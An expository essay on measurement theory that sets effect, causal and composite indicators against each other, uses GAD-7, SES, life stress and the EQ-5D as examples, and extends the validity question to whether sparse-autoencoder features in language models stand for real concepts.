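# Reflective and formative measurement, realist accounts of construct validity, and when a neural-network feature counts as a real concept

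## The claim to be judged: that a score or a feature measures something real

Psychologists and social scientists cannot directly observe much of what they want to measure, so they combine things they can observe, such as answers to a questionnaire, into a score. The property the score is supposed to measure is the *construct*, and each observation that goes into the score is an *indicator*. *A critical review of scoring options for clinical measurement tools* (Avila, Stinson and colleagues, 2015) gives melancholia as an example of a construct, with depressed mood, tiredness and disturbed sleep as its indicators. Calling melancholia a construct means only that a theory postulates it. Psychologists and philosophers have disagreed for decades about what would settle whether people really have such a property, an *attribute* that a questionnaire could detect.

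The question also arises for artificial neural networks. Researchers extract quantities from inside a network and give them names like "cat" or "Golden Gate Bridge", and someone then has to judge whether each name is accurate. The extraction methods resemble psychology's more than one might expect.

### Three examples

The Generalized Anxiety Disorder-7, or GAD-7, is a questionnaire with seven items on anxiety symptoms over the past two weeks, such as feeling nervous or worrying about different things. According to *Do what matters, no matter what! Factorizing positive activities during COVID-19 lockdown*, people answer each item from 0 ("not at all") to 3 ("nearly every day"), giving a total from 0 to 21, with higher totals indicating more severe anxiety. Most people would say that the questionnaire measures something and that what it measures is anxiety.

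Socioeconomic status (SES) is a less clear case of a score that measures something real. Researchers calculate it from income, education, occupation and sometimes many other variables. *Studying Socioeconomic Status* (Antonoplis, 2022) reviewed 152 psychology articles on SES from 2000 to 2019 and found that 79.6% gave no theoretical definition of it. Together, the articles used 147 different procedures to measure it.

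Suppose researchers analyse a language model and find an internal quantity that is high on passages like "I'm not sure that's right" and "she wondered whether the letter was genuine". They label it "the text expresses doubt". The label seems to fit the passages they looked at.

### Answers that rise and fall together

Take six imaginary people and three questions of the GAD-7 kind.

| Person | Nervous | Worrying | Trouble relaxing |
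|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| E | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| F | 3 | 2 | 3 |

*Variance* shows how much people's answers to one question differ. It is the average of the squared distances between each person's answer and the group's average. For nervousness, the average answer is 1.33 and the variance is 1.22. *Correlation* shows how closely two sets of answers rise and fall together. It runs from −1 (one falls in a perfectly straight line as the other rises) through 0 (no tendency either way) to 1 (both rise together in a perfectly straight line). In the table, nervousness and trouble relaxing correlate at 0.86, and each correlates with worrying at 0.69.

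Factor analysis tries to account for correlations like these with a smaller number of unobserved variables, called *latent variables* or, in this setting, *factors*. Each indicator has a *loading*, which measures how strongly it moves with the factor. One factor is enough for the table. If nervousness and trouble relaxing have loadings of 0.93 and worrying has a loading of 0.75, the product of any two loadings equals the correlation between those two answers, apart from rounding.

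The one-factor model matches the correlations exactly because the analyst had three loadings to choose and three correlations to match. It would have matched just as exactly if all three correlations had been 0.5, or if something else had made the answers correlate, so the match isn't evidence of a common cause. With more indicators the model can fail to fit, so a good fit is better evidence, though still weaker than people tend to assume. A state of anxiety may produce all the answers. Or worrying may keep people from relaxing, and being unable to relax may make them nervous, with nothing further behind the symptoms. *Reconciling Latent Variables and Networks* (2026), drawing on the psychometrician Denny Borsboom, notes that variables which influence one another in pairs generate data that latent variable models tend to fit reasonably well. Kruasom (2026), in *Reflective, formative, hybrid,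 and composite measurement models in social science research*, adds that answers can also correlate because the questions share a method or a wording.

SES also yields a factor. *Socioeconomic status and educational inequality* fitted one factor to four indicators: a family's own view of its finances, its income, and each parent's education. The loadings ran from 0.37 to 0.77 in one sample and from 0.40 to 0.86 in the other. The study reports an acceptable fit, although in both samples at least one fit statistic missed the cut-off it cites. Even a perfect fit would not show whether a single family status causes the income and each parent's education, and it would be odd to think so.

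Some papers don't treat the output of factor analysis as a finding about what exists. *FactorFlow* (2026) describes exploratory factor analysis, which starts without a fixed structure, as mainly a way to generate hypotheses for confirmatory factor analysis to test. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026), a factor analysis of behavioural traits in AI models, found three factors that recurred closely across three base models, but says each factor's name describes its dominant loadings "rather than a shared construct".

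### Activations and sparse autoencoders

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. For every token, each layer of the network computes a list of numbers called *activations*. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, the list that passes from layer to layer has 2,304 numbers.

A single neuron often responds strongly to several concepts that look unrelated, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Researchers therefore search across all the numbers inside the network, its activations, for directions, which are particular mixtures of those numbers. A *feature* is a direction of this kind, or a unit learned from the activations, that someone proposes as standing for something. Barez and colleagues use the word more strictly, requiring that a feature's activation predict a concept's presence and also make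 a causal difference to it. Their definition requires this to be shown before something is called a feature, while the weaker one leaves open whether the proposal is right.

The most common tool for finding candidate features is the *sparse autoencoder* (SAE), a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to understand. It turns the list of activations into a much longer list in which nearly every entry is zero, then rebuilds the original activations from the few nonzero entries. Each entry in the longer list is an *SAE unit*. Researchers train the SAE to rebuild the activations accurately with few active (nonzero) units. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs with 73,728 units on a layer of Gemma-2-2B, with settings that kept between 80 and 320 of them active at a time.

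This training doesn't use labels such as "doubt", "cat" or "bridge". Researchers add labels afterwards, usually with another language model, because nobody can inspect tens of thousands of units by hand. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) describes the routine. Researchers collect the passages on which a unit is most active and prompt a language model to explain what activates it. To score the explanation, they show a language model some passages with tokens marked, and ask it to use the explanation to identify the passages in which the marked tokens really activated the unit. A high score means that the explanation fits the unit's activations. "The text expresses doubt" would be an explanation of this kind, written by a language model from a sample of the unit's activity.

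### A procedure that always returns something

Factor analysis returns factors, and an SAE returns units, from almost any data. Obtaining a factor or unit therefore does not show that it corresponds to a real attribute, even if it has a readable label.

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) on Pythia language models with 70 million to nearly 7 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training), and on versions of the same models with random parameters. In many settings, the SAE feature labels scored about as well for the randomised models as for the trained ones. In a control condition that replaced each token's representation with random noise, the labels scored near chance, so the scoring method could produce low scores.

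Text has a great deal of structure, and the study suggests that even an untrained network may pass much of it along, so the units from random networks could still have been responding to that structure. Units from the randomised networks also tended to fire on one token or a handful, while units from trained networks became less tied to particular tokens in the deeper layers. The gap in label scores was also wider in the small models. But the result does show that a convincing label for a unit is not enough to infer that the network has learned the concept.

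### Summary, prediction and measurement

People who say that a score "works" may be making any of three claims, and each needs its own evidence.

One claim is that the score summarises data well. The GAD-7 total replaces seven numbers with one, and if the seven answers correlate strongly, little information is lost. For an SAE, the equivalent is reconstructing the activations accurately. Korznikov and colleagues tested whether accurate reconstruction shows that an SAE has found the true features, using artificial activations built from 3,200 features they had chosen themselves. In the more realistic version of the test, where some features occurred far more often than others, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true features and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. The share of variance explained was therefore a poor guide to how many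 true features an SAE had recovered. The SAEs had found the most common features and missed nearly all the rare ones. In an easier version, where every feature was equally common, TopK recovered almost all of them.

A different claim is that the score predicts something. Antonoplis points out that in 2016 Americans with higher incomes were more likely to vote for Donald Trump, and Americans with more education were more likely to vote for Hillary Clinton. Researchers use both income and education as measures of socioeconomic status (SES). If both measure SES, then higher SES made people more likely to vote for each candidate over the other. The predictions are sound as claims about income and education, and they conflict only when someone reads them as findings about one underlying thing.

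People can also check predictions in a way that they can't check measurements. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (2026) draws this contrast for machine learning. In ordinary supervised learning, the target is specified in advance and independently of the model. When people instead treat the model's output as a measurement of some unobserved quantity, they have no such target, and several ways of turning the data into numbers may be equally admissible. Getting the same output every time doesn't help them choose between these. For example, the doubt unit might respond to the word "perhaps" rather than to doubt, and still predict very accurately which essays a teacher will mark down as timid.

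The remaining claim is that people, or texts, differ in some attribute and that the score measures how they differ. This can hold where the other claims fail. A bathroom scale measures weight but is no use for predicting votes. A noisy set of questions may pick up a real attribute and still summarise the answers badly. The reverse is also common, which is why Kruasom warns that a measure may look reliable or predictively useful while it remains unclear what sort of thing it measures.

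### Four standards, and an order for taking them up

What evidence would be enough for the measurement claim depends on whom one asks. The literature offers four main standards.

- Effects of a common cause: the indicators must be effects of the construct, in the way that (to borrow an example from *Measuring the Unmeasurable*) a person's mathematical skill causes their answer to "Does two plus two equal four?"
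- Composite by definition: the construct simply is a stated weighted combination of its components, so a score is correct when it combines the right components with the right weights.
- Place in a nomological network: the score must behave as it should if the construct obeys the laws that a theory lays down between it, other constructs and observations, a standard that goes back to a 1955 paper by Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl.
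- Existence and causation: the attribute must exist, and differences in it must cause differences in the scores, which is the core of Borsboom's realist account of validity.

Writers often call composites *formative*, and confusingly they use the same word for indicators that are causes of a construct distinct from them.

A judge does best to begin with how the indicators relate to the construct, because that determines what counts as evidence. If answers to the GAD-7 did not correlate, that would count against the idea that one state of anxiety produces them all, whereas a lack of correlation between income and education would not count against a composite of the two. Kruasom complains that applied researchers often run the software first and then infer the nature of the construct from the output. After choosing a relation, the judge should test it as far as data can, and then examine the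 laws expected to connect the construct to other things, such as what should raise anxiety, what anxiety should affect, and whether the scores follow. Existence and causation come last, because the judge has to know which attribute is supposed to exist before looking for it. Some inquiries can properly end sooner. For example, a ministry that defines SES by a formula to distribute school funds may not need to ask whether the formula tracks anything beyond itself.

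The same steps apply to the doubt unit, but the question of existence comes up twice. Hardly anyone will deny that some texts express doubt, but it is much less obvious that anything in the network stands for doubt. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) uses "representation" only for internal states that stand for something, as the symbol "2" stands for a number, and not for every pattern of activity. The unit is also part of the SAE, and we only infer that the network has a corresponding feature. Barez and colleagues warn that a stand-in model of this kind may contain features that the original lacks.

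## Deciding whether indicators are effects, causes or components

An indicator may be an effect, a cause or a component of a construct. Losing a job, for example, might be a cause of stress. Each relation has its own equation, but the equations look similar enough that people often mix them up.

### Three equations

For effect indicators, the equation is

y = Λη + ε

Here y is a person's list of answers, η (eta) is their level of the construct, and Λ (capital lambda) and ε (epsilon) hold the loadings and the errors, one of each per answer. Every variable is measured from its average, so the equation needs no constants. For a single question, the equation might be "nervousness = 0.9 × anxiety + error". The error covers everything else that affected that answer, such as too much coffee or a misread question. Analysts usually assume that the errors are unrelated to the construct and to each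 other, which leaves the construct as the only reason the answers correlate.

For causal indicators, the construct moves to the left-hand side:

η = γ′x + ζ

The letter x now stands for the list of indicators, and γ (gamma) for the list of coefficients that give each indicator's effect on the construct. The term γ′x is the sum of the indicators, each multiplied by its coefficient. The last term, ζ (zeta), stands for every cause of the construct that isn't on the list. Suppose stress = 2 × job loss + 3 × divorce + ζ, with each event scored 1 if it happened and 0 if it didn't. Two people who have each lost a job and divorced get 5 from the events, but one may be far more stressed because her ζ is higher, perhaps because she is also caring for a sick parent.

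For a composite, the equation is

c = w′x

where c is the composite and w is the list of weights. Nothing is left over. If the weights are 2 and 3, everyone who has lost a job and divorced scores exactly 5. Someone may object that 5 is a poor guide to how she feels, but she can't say that the sum is wrong.

The equation for a composite has no ζ, unlike the equation for a construct with causal indicators. *Three Cs in Measurement Models* (Bollen and Bauldry, 2011) also points out that the coefficients in γ, unlike the weights in w, are causal claims. If the 2 for job loss is a coefficient in γ, losing a job should raise a person's stress by 2 on average, other things being equal, whereas a 2 in w means that somebody chose to count job loss twice.

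Including ζ also commits the researcher to the claim that stress is something other than the listed indicators, because it has causes that aren't on the list. Stress could therefore rise while every listed indicator stayed the same, whereas a composite changes only if its components do. A composite can also be inaccurate even though it has no error term. As Kruasom notes, the components may themselves contain errors, and a sum of misreported incomes is wrong even if the addition is exact.

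### Causes and effects in one model

A construct with only causal indicators poses a practical problem. Researchers observe x but not η, so they have nothing from which to estimate γ. One observed effect helps. Suppose that y₁ = η + ε₁, where a loading of 1 gives the construct the same units as the answer. Replacing η with its own equation gives

y₁ = γ′x + (ζ + ε₁)

Ordinary regression can now estimate γ, but it can't separate ζ from ε₁. If two people with the same history give different answers, researchers can't tell whether their stress differed or one of them answered carelessly. A second effect indicator solves this, provided its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Anything the two answers still share after researchers control for x must come from ζ.

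The resulting model, called the *multiple indicators, multiple causes* (MIMIC) model, combines η = γ′x + ζ with y = Λη + ε. Bollen and Bauldry illustrate it with 483 people from the 1991 General Social Survey, a survey of American adults. The construct is perceived health, and its causal indicators are whether a person was ill enough to see a doctor in the past year, was hospitalised or disabled in that year, and was hospitalised or disabled in the four years before that. Its effect indicators are people's rating of their own health and their satisfaction with it.

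### How one distinction became several

In the first factor analysis, in 1904, Charles Spearman treated intelligence as the cause of test scores, and most later researchers also treated their own indicators as effects without discussing the choice. The sociologist H. M. Blalock seems to have been the first to separate cause indicators from effect indicators, in 1964. In 1982 Fornell and Bookstein used "formative" for indicators that combine into a composite such as a "marketing mix".

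In a 1991 article that introduced the issue to many more psychologists, Bollen and Lennox questioned standard advice such as choosing indicators that correlate with one another. Bollen and Davis (2009) recall in *Causal Indicator Models* that interest seemed to grow in response, although the 1991 article gave little guidance on how to analyse causal indicators.

As interest grew, the word "formative" came to be used for causal indicators as well as composites. The two are easily confused, as in *The Puzzling Unidimensionality of DSM-5 Substance Use Disorder Diagnoses* (MacCoun, 2013). Its formative equation has an error term, which suits causal indicators, but it describes formative models as "measurement by fiat", in which an authority decrees what the construct means, and this description fits composites instead.

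Bollen and Bauldry (2011) proposed distinguishing causal indicators, composite indicators and *covariates*. Age, sex and race, for example, may affect perceived health, but they are not part of what "perceived health" means. Researchers include such covariates only to avoid biased estimates of the other effects. Covariates and causal indicators enter the equation in the same way, as an x with a coefficient in γ, so researchers can tell them apart only by the definition of the construct.

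Bollen and Bauldry also expect the coefficient of a causal indicator to stay about the same whichever outcome a researcher studies. If losing a job raises stress by a certain amount, it does so whether the researcher then studies sleep or drinking. The weights of a composite may well change with the outcome, because researchers often choose the weights that best predict that outcome.

### Questions to ask about the indicators

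Methodologists have converged on a handful of questions for telling these relations apart. Most are thought experiments.

| Question | Effect indicators | Causal indicators | Composite |
|---|---|---|---|
| If the construct changed, would every indicator move? | Yes | Not necessarily | No, a change in one component is enough |
| If one indicator changed by itself, would the construct change? | No | Yes, on average | Yes, by arithmetic |
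| What does dropping an indicator cost? | Precision | Coverage of the construct, and perhaps accurate estimates for the other causes | The original meaning of the score |
| Must the indicators correlate? | Yes | No | No |
| Can we define the construct without the list? | Yes | Yes | No |

Perceived health illustrates the first two questions. If people came to see themselves as healthier, we would expect them to rate their health more highly and be more satisfied with it, but this would not change whether they were hospitalized last year. A hospital stay, however, would probably make them think worse of their health. Bollen and Bauldry therefore treat the ratings as effects and the medical events as causes.

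Stenner, Burdick and Stone (2008), in *Formative and Reflective Models*, compare a reading test with a form on which a teacher records facts about each pupil, such as free school lunches, magazines at home and placement in a reading group. Removing a few questions from the test leaves it a test of reading, but removing a few facts from the form could change what the total means. Stenner and colleagues say that causation on the form runs from the facts to the construct. That seems wrong for reading-group placement, since a teacher presumably places pupils according to how well they read. A single list can include indicators with different roles, so a judge should ask the questions about each indicator separately.

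Correlations are easier to check, but they are also easy to misread. In the perceived health data, the two ratings correlated at 0.56, as effects of one construct should. Hospitalisation in the past year correlated at −0.23 with hospitalisation in the four years before, which would be odd if both were effects of poor perceived health but not if both were causes of it. But a weak correlation might just mean that the effect indicators are poor, and a strong one doesn't rule out causal indicators or a composite. Statistical tests can provide evidence against a chosen causal direction, but Bollen and Bauldry stress that none is definitive.

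Only the last question in the table cleanly separates causal indicators from a composite. Researchers most often leave this question unanswered because answering it requires defining the construct. If they can say what stress is without listing events, they can ask whether they have missed any of its causes. Otherwise they have a composite, and whether composites measure anything is disputed.

### When the relation deserves the word "cause"

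Edwards and Bagozzi (2000) noticed in *On the Nature and Direction of Relationships Between Constructs and Measures* that writers on measurement used causal language freely but seldom asked what would justify it. They applied four conditions for causation, commonly used by social scientists, to the relationship between constructs and measures.

- The construct and the measure must be distinct things. Someone who defines intelligence as whatever the Stanford-Binet test measures fails this condition.
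- They must vary together. Nobody can observe the construct directly, so researchers have to infer this from correlations among measures or from thought experiments.
- The cause must come before the effect.
- The researcher must rule out rival explanations. In one study that Edwards and Bagozzi cite, small gifts such as cookies affected hospital employees' scores for job satisfaction, so differences in the scores need not have come from differences in how satisfied people were with their jobs.

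Edwards and Bagozzi define a measure as the recorded score, and this makes trouble for causal indicators. A number in a spreadsheet column headed "years of schooling" can't raise anyone's social standing. The schooling did that, and the schooling also led to the number. If ξ (xi) stands for the real schooling, income and so on, the more accurate model has two equations:

x = Λξ + δ and η = γ′ξ + ζ

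where δ (delta) is the error in the records. The score and the construct are then correlated because they share a cause, and neither causes the other. The usual causal-indicator equation is the special case in which every record is perfect.

How much this matters depends on how accurate the records are. A university's list of its graduates is probably accurate enough for the simpler equation to do little harm, but a survey that asks people to remember every stressful event from last year may not be.

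### Socioeconomic status

If a woman finishes a degree while her job, pay and address stay the same, her socioeconomic status (SES) goes up, as Stenner and colleagues point out. A promotion might raise it again without any change in her education. Education, occupation and income therefore look like causes or components of SES rather than effects of it.

Whether education, income and occupational prestige are causes or components of SES depends on what the researcher means by SES. Bollen and Bauldry define it as a person's overall standing in a society's system of social ranks. On that definition, a famous surname may raise someone's SES even if no researcher has recorded it, so the model needs a disturbance term, ζ, and the three indicators are causal. If a ministry defines SES by a formula, the indicators in the formula are components of a composite, because a surname that isn't in the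 formula can't affect the score.

Kruasom adds two possibilities. One is that an underlying social position produces people's education, income and occupation, which would make them effect indicators after all. A researcher would need to explain how, which is easier for children, whose family's position affects how long they stay in school, than for adults who left school decades ago. The other is a MIMIC model, in which resources such as income cause a distinct social position, which then affects how people rate their own status or what opportunities they have.

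The name "SES" and the variety of its indicators therefore don't settle which model is right, though researchers sometimes call SES formative because of that variety alone. Kruasom proposes that researchers work through five stages: decide what kind of thing the construct is, give each indicator a role, write the equations, choose evidence that suits those equations, and limit the conclusions to the setting. They may return to an earlier stage if they run into problems at a later one.

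Kruasom also uses the example of digital capability. An employee's digital capability may be an ability that shows up across tasks, which suits effect indicators. A company's may consist of equipment, skilled staff, data rules and money. A company with excellent equipment but nobody who can use it lacks part of that capability, rather than having an imprecise version of it. The company's components therefore belong in a composite, even though the same term describes the employee's ability.

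The framework is useful for making researchers write down their assumptions, so that others can see where they disagree. Kruasom does not claim to have shown that different researchers who follow these stages would reach the same answer.

### Life stress

Bollen and Lennox gave life stress as an example of a construct with causal indicators, and listed job loss, divorce, recent injury and a death in the family. The death is the clearest case, because it causes stress and the survivor's stress doesn't normally cause it. With divorce and job loss, causation may run both ways, because a person under stress may quarrel more at home or work badly.

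"Life stress" also has more than one meaning. If it means the number of stressful events a person has been through, the events are components and there is no ζ. If it means the strain a person is under, the events are causes, and ζ includes everything else that makes one person more strained than another who went through the same events. Poor sleep and irritability are plausible effects of strain, so a researcher who also asked about them could fit a MIMIC model.

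When Edwards and Bagozzi were writing, the most widely used list of such events was the 43-item Social Readjustment Rating Scale. Its creators wanted to measure how much a person's usual pattern of life had changed, and for how long. Some later researchers calculated the scale's internal consistency, as if the events were effects of one underlying stress. Others objected that the items describe separate events that have no reason to occur together, and one group proposed treating the items as causes.

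Edwards and Bagozzi accept neither reading. The scores are distinct from the change in a person's life and probably vary with it, but they need not come before it. A score has to come after the event it records, but it may come before or after the change that the event brings about. They argue that a better explanation is that each event both disrupts the person's life and leads them to tick a box, with forgetting and misreporting adding error. This is a sound correction to the claim that scores cause stress, but it does not address the more interesting claim that events cause stress.

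### Depression and general health

The Patient Health Questionnaire-9 (PHQ-9) scores nine symptoms of depression, such as low mood, tiredness and poor concentration, from 0 to 3 each. Researchers usually treat the answers as effects of depression. *Depicting patient-reported outcome measures within directed acyclic graphs* (Franklin, Peasgood and Tennant, 2025) also works through a model in which "depression" is our name for a certain pattern of symptoms, which can have separate causes. A person might be tired because of age, for example, and sleep badly for some other reason. The paper calls this model formative. Because the symptoms fully determine the construct in this model, the construct is a composite.

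The choice affects what a trial of treatment can show. Suppose cognitive behavioural therapy reduces people's overeating but does nothing for their depression. Their answers on appetite improve, so their total symptom score falls. If the symptoms are effects of depression, the lower total is misleading, because the therapy changed appetite without changing depression. If depression just is the weighted total, the patients have become less depressed. Most people would find that hard to accept, which favours treating the symptoms as effects, though it doesn't rule out that the symptoms cause one another.

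Researchers disagree more sharply about the EQ-5D, a health questionnaire with one item each on mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. Franklin and colleagues think it more plausible that health-related quality of life summarises the five than that it causes them. If it caused them, improving someone's quality of life would make them walk better.

In *Exploring the causal and effect nature of EQ-5D dimensions*, Gamst-Klaussen, Gudex and Olsen (2018) treat pain and anxiety as causal indicators, and mobility, self-care and usual activities as effect indicators. Pain makes it harder to walk, which can make it harder to wash or go to work.

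The two views may be compatible. Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues describe how health problems affect one another, and they are probably right that pain limits what people can do. But users of the EQ-5D commonly look up a person's five answers in a table that assigns a value to each combination, based on people's preferences between states of health. The value depends only on the five answers and the table, so anyone interpreting it should treat it as a composite, even if some of the health problems cause others.

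Experts can also treat one list of indicators in two ways without noticing. Under the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, a patient qualifies for a diagnosis of substance use disorder by meeting at least two of 11 criteria, including craving and withdrawal. MacCoun observes that experts argue for years about which criteria belong, while statisticians fit a single factor to them and treat them as roughly interchangeable. The single-factor model puts whatever distinguishes withdrawal from craving into the error terms, which would leave experts little reason to argue about which criteria to include.

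MacCoun concludes that a formative model better describes how the committee arrived at its list. That may well be true, but it doesn't show that the disorder itself is a composite, because doctors could argue just as long about which symptoms are the most reliable effects of a disease.

### Deleting the items that don't fit

The commonest mistake is to choose a composite and then edit it as if it were a list of effects. Researchers often check a questionnaire with Cronbach's alpha, a measure of how far its items vary together. When all the items have the same variance, the formula is

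α = k r̄ / (1 + (k − 1) r̄)

where k is the number of items and r̄ is the average correlation between pairs of them. Many researchers want an alpha of at least 0.7, and a quick way to raise it is to delete whichever item correlates least with the rest.

Suppose a score counts four equally common stressful events: job loss, divorce, injury and a death in the family. The first three correlate with each other at 0.5, and a death in the family correlates with none of them. The six correlations average 0.25, so alpha is 0.57. Dropping the death item raises the average correlation to 0.5 and alpha to 0.75. The scale now looks more reliable, but it gives a man whose only stressful event was his wife's death a score of zero, the same as someone who had an uneventful year.

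This kind of pruning can be reasonable with effect indicators, because an item that hardly correlates with the others may be a bad item, and removing it needn't change what the rest measure. But with a composite or causal indicators, the weakly correlated item may be the only one that covers its part of the construct. Kruasom calls the gradual result *construct drift*. Researchers start with a broad list, remove the weak items, and report a reliable scale under the old name, although it now covers less than the name suggests.

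*Improving usability benchmarking for the eHealth domain* is about a questionnaire for digital health services. To check the internal consistency of a group of items on basic system performance, the questionnaire's developers switched their model from formative to reflective. They then removed one item because its loading was below 0.7. The item may have been dispensable, but a low loading couldn't show that if the items were meant to cover different aspects of performance, as the formative model implied.

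*Enhancing adverse drug reaction reporting through a pharmacy-led multi-component intervention*, by contrast, specified its eight questionnaire items on barriers to reporting harmful drug reactions as a formative index in advance, and kept all eight even though their average correlation was close to zero and their alpha was negative. Those results would be a serious problem for effect indicators, but barriers don't have to occur together. Someone who has no time to file a report may know where to send it, and either lacking time or not knowing where to send the report can be enough to stop them.

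Specifying in advance whether items are reflective or formative matters because calling them formative afterwards is a convenient excuse for low reliability. Edwards and Bagozzi found several articles in which researchers obtained low reliability and only then suggested that their measures were formative. Even if the items are formative, the researcher still has to show that they are the right ones.

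## Testing the chosen direction against data

Treating four answers as effects of one construct implies a particular pattern of correlations among them, which data can contradict. Composites and causal indicators imply no such pattern, so researchers mostly test the claim of a common cause.

### What a single common cause implies

Suppose the construct η and all four answers have a variance of 1, and the loadings are 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5. The first two answers are

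y₁ = 0.8η + ε₁ and y₂ = 0.7η + ε₂

On this scale, the correlation between two answers is the average of their product. Multiplying out y₁y₂ gives 0.56η² plus three terms that each contain an error. The average of η² is 1, and the other three terms average zero because the errors are unrelated to the construct and to each other. The correlation is therefore 0.56, the product of the two loadings. The other pairs work the same way.

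| | Answer 1 | Answer 2 | Answer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 2 | 0.56 | | |
| Answer 3 | 0.48 | 0.42 | |
| Answer 4 | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 |

These correlations disappear among people with the same level of η. For them 0.8η and 0.7η are constants, so only the errors differ, and those are unrelated. *Unidimensional factor models imply weaker partial correlations than zero-order correlations* (2016) calls this independence probably the most fundamental condition of the one-factor model.

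But nobody can sort people by η, only by their other answers, which are imperfect guides to it. Holding answers 3 and 4 fixed therefore lowers the correlation between answers 1 and 2 from 0.56 to 0.40, but not to zero. The 2016 paper shows that in a one-factor model, holding the other answers fixed always moves the correlation between two answers closer to zero. If two answers correlated more strongly once the others were held fixed, that would count against a single factor.

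A sharper check comes from splitting the four answers into two pairs and multiplying the two correlations. There are three ways to do this:

r₁₂ × r₃₄ = 0.56 × 0.30 = 0.168

r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.48 × 0.35 = 0.168

r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.40 × 0.42 = 0.168

The products are equal because each contains every loading exactly once (0.8 × 0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5), and they would be equal for any other loadings. A *tetrad* is the difference between two of these products, and it *vanishes* when it equals zero. *A generalized tetrad constraint for testing conditional independence given a latent variable* (2025) traces the problem to Spearman's 1904 work on intelligence.

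The three answers in the earlier anxiety example had as many correlations as loadings, but four answers have six correlations and only four loadings. This leaves two restrictions that the data can violate, which are two of the three tetrads. The third follows from them, because if the first product equals the second and the second equals the third, the first must equal the third.

Now take four answers with r₁₂ = 0.50, r₃₄ = 0.40 and every other correlation at 0.10. The products are 0.20, 0.01 and 0.01. One common cause would need loadings whose overall product was 0.20 and also 0.01, so the one-factor model fails. (Holding the other answers fixed would not have revealed this, since all six correlations do move towards zero.)

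The same four answers can still be added into a composite. If each has a weight of 1, someone with standardised answers of 1, 0, −1 and 2 scores 2, and the correlations don't make that sum wrong. But the correlations do suggest a different model. One of the three tetrads still vanishes, and according to *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* (2012), exactly one vanishing tetrad is expected when one latent variable causes two of the answers and another causes the other two.

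### Bollen and Ting's test

Tetrads in a sample will rarely be exactly zero, even if one cause produced all the answers. In *A Tetrad Test for Causal Indicators*, Bollen and Ting (2000) proposed using them to distinguish causal from effect indicators. The researcher writes down which tetrads should vanish under a model, drops the redundant ones, and calculates the rest from the sample. The researcher then uses a single chi-square statistic to test whether they are further from zero than chance would explain. The calculation uses covariances, which are correlations before standardising, but the logic is the same.

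If every indicator is a cause, no tetrad has to vanish, because the model does not restrict how the causes correlate. Models with both cause and effect indicators fall in between. The test can compare two models when every tetrad that should vanish under the first should also vanish under the second. It then examines only the tetrads that should vanish under the second model but not the first. If these clearly don't vanish, the researcher prefers the first model, which is less restrictive.

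Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues used this method on the five EQ-5D items, with answers from 7,933 people in six countries. Five items make five groups of four, and each group has three tetrads, so a model in which all five items are effects implies 15 vanishing tetrads. The number falls to nine if pain and anxiety are causes and the other three items are effects, and to three if mobility is also a cause.

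The last of these models fitted best. The researchers had expected mobility to be partly an effect, but they concluded that it behaved mostly as a causal indicator.

The published correlations give a rough idea of why. For mobility, self-care, usual activities and anxiety, the three products are 0.23, 0.20 and 0.15. Both of the more restrictive models require all three to be equal. The model with mobility as a cause requires only the first two to be equal, and those two are the closest together.

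This is useful evidence against treating all five items as effects, but weaker evidence that mobility is a cause. People might answer the mobility and usual-activities questions similarly for a reason unrelated to their overall health, such as thinking of the same bad day, and that would also stop tetrads from vanishing. And with almost 8,000 respondents, the test can detect departures too small to matter.

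Bollen, Lennox and Dahly had earlier applied the test to health-related quality of life in *Practical Application of the Vanishing Tetrad Test for Causal Indicator Measurement Models* (2009). Gamst-Klaussen and colleagues report that this study used eight items from a cancer questionnaire and concluded that symptoms such as shortness of breath and lack of appetite were causes, while ratings of overall health and quality of life were effects. The two applications agree about symptoms, but both share the method's weaknesses.

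In simulations for *Bootstrapping a Test Statistic for Vanishing Tetrads*, Bollen and Ting (1998) found that the test statistic strayed further from its theoretical distribution as the sample shrank and the number of tetrads grew. They developed a version of the test that estimates the distribution by repeatedly resampling the data.

### Why passing is not proof

Suppose all six correlations are 0.30. Every product is then 0.09, so every tetrad vanishes. A single cause with four loadings of about 0.55 would produce this pattern, but so would many other things, such as a composite whose four components happen to correlate at 0.30.

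Rigdon, Preacher and colleagues (2011) include partly overlapping cognitive processes among the alternatives to a common cause. For example, four tests might each draw on a random 30% of a very large pool of independent mental processes. If each score is the sum of the processes the test uses, any two tests correlate at about 0.30, because each shares about 30% of its processes with the other. The tetrads vanish, or very nearly, although nothing in the pool corresponds to a general ability. *Interpreting psychometric models* (2019) describes another alternative, in which behaviours correlate because they reinforce one another.

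Unequal correlations don't remove the ambiguity. Return to the loadings of 0.8, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.5, and let the first three answers be about nervousness, worrying and trouble relaxing. The fourth is about pressure at work. Anxious people may feel under more pressure, which would make the fourth answer an effect of anxiety with a loading of 0.5. But pressure may instead make people anxious:

η = 0.5x + ζ

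where x is the pressure and ζ stands for the other causes of anxiety. Pressure now correlates with nervousness at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40, with worrying at 0.35 and with trouble relaxing at 0.30. These are exactly the correlations in the first table, even though the arrow points the other way.

A third model also fits the same correlations. Pressure at work could be an effect of another latent variable, such as having a difficult manager, with a loading of 0.8. If that variable correlates with anxiety at 0.625, the product of the two values is 0.5, so the correlations stay the same. *Learning Measurement Models for Unobserved Variables* states the general result that if one latent variable causes three indicators and another causes the fourth, all three tetrads vanish regardless of how the two latent variables are related.

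Collecting more data doesn't help, because the three models predict the same correlations at any sample size. Adding more effects of anxiety doesn't help either. If only one indicator is causal, every tetrad is zero however many effects there are, so the tetrad test can't detect that indicator.

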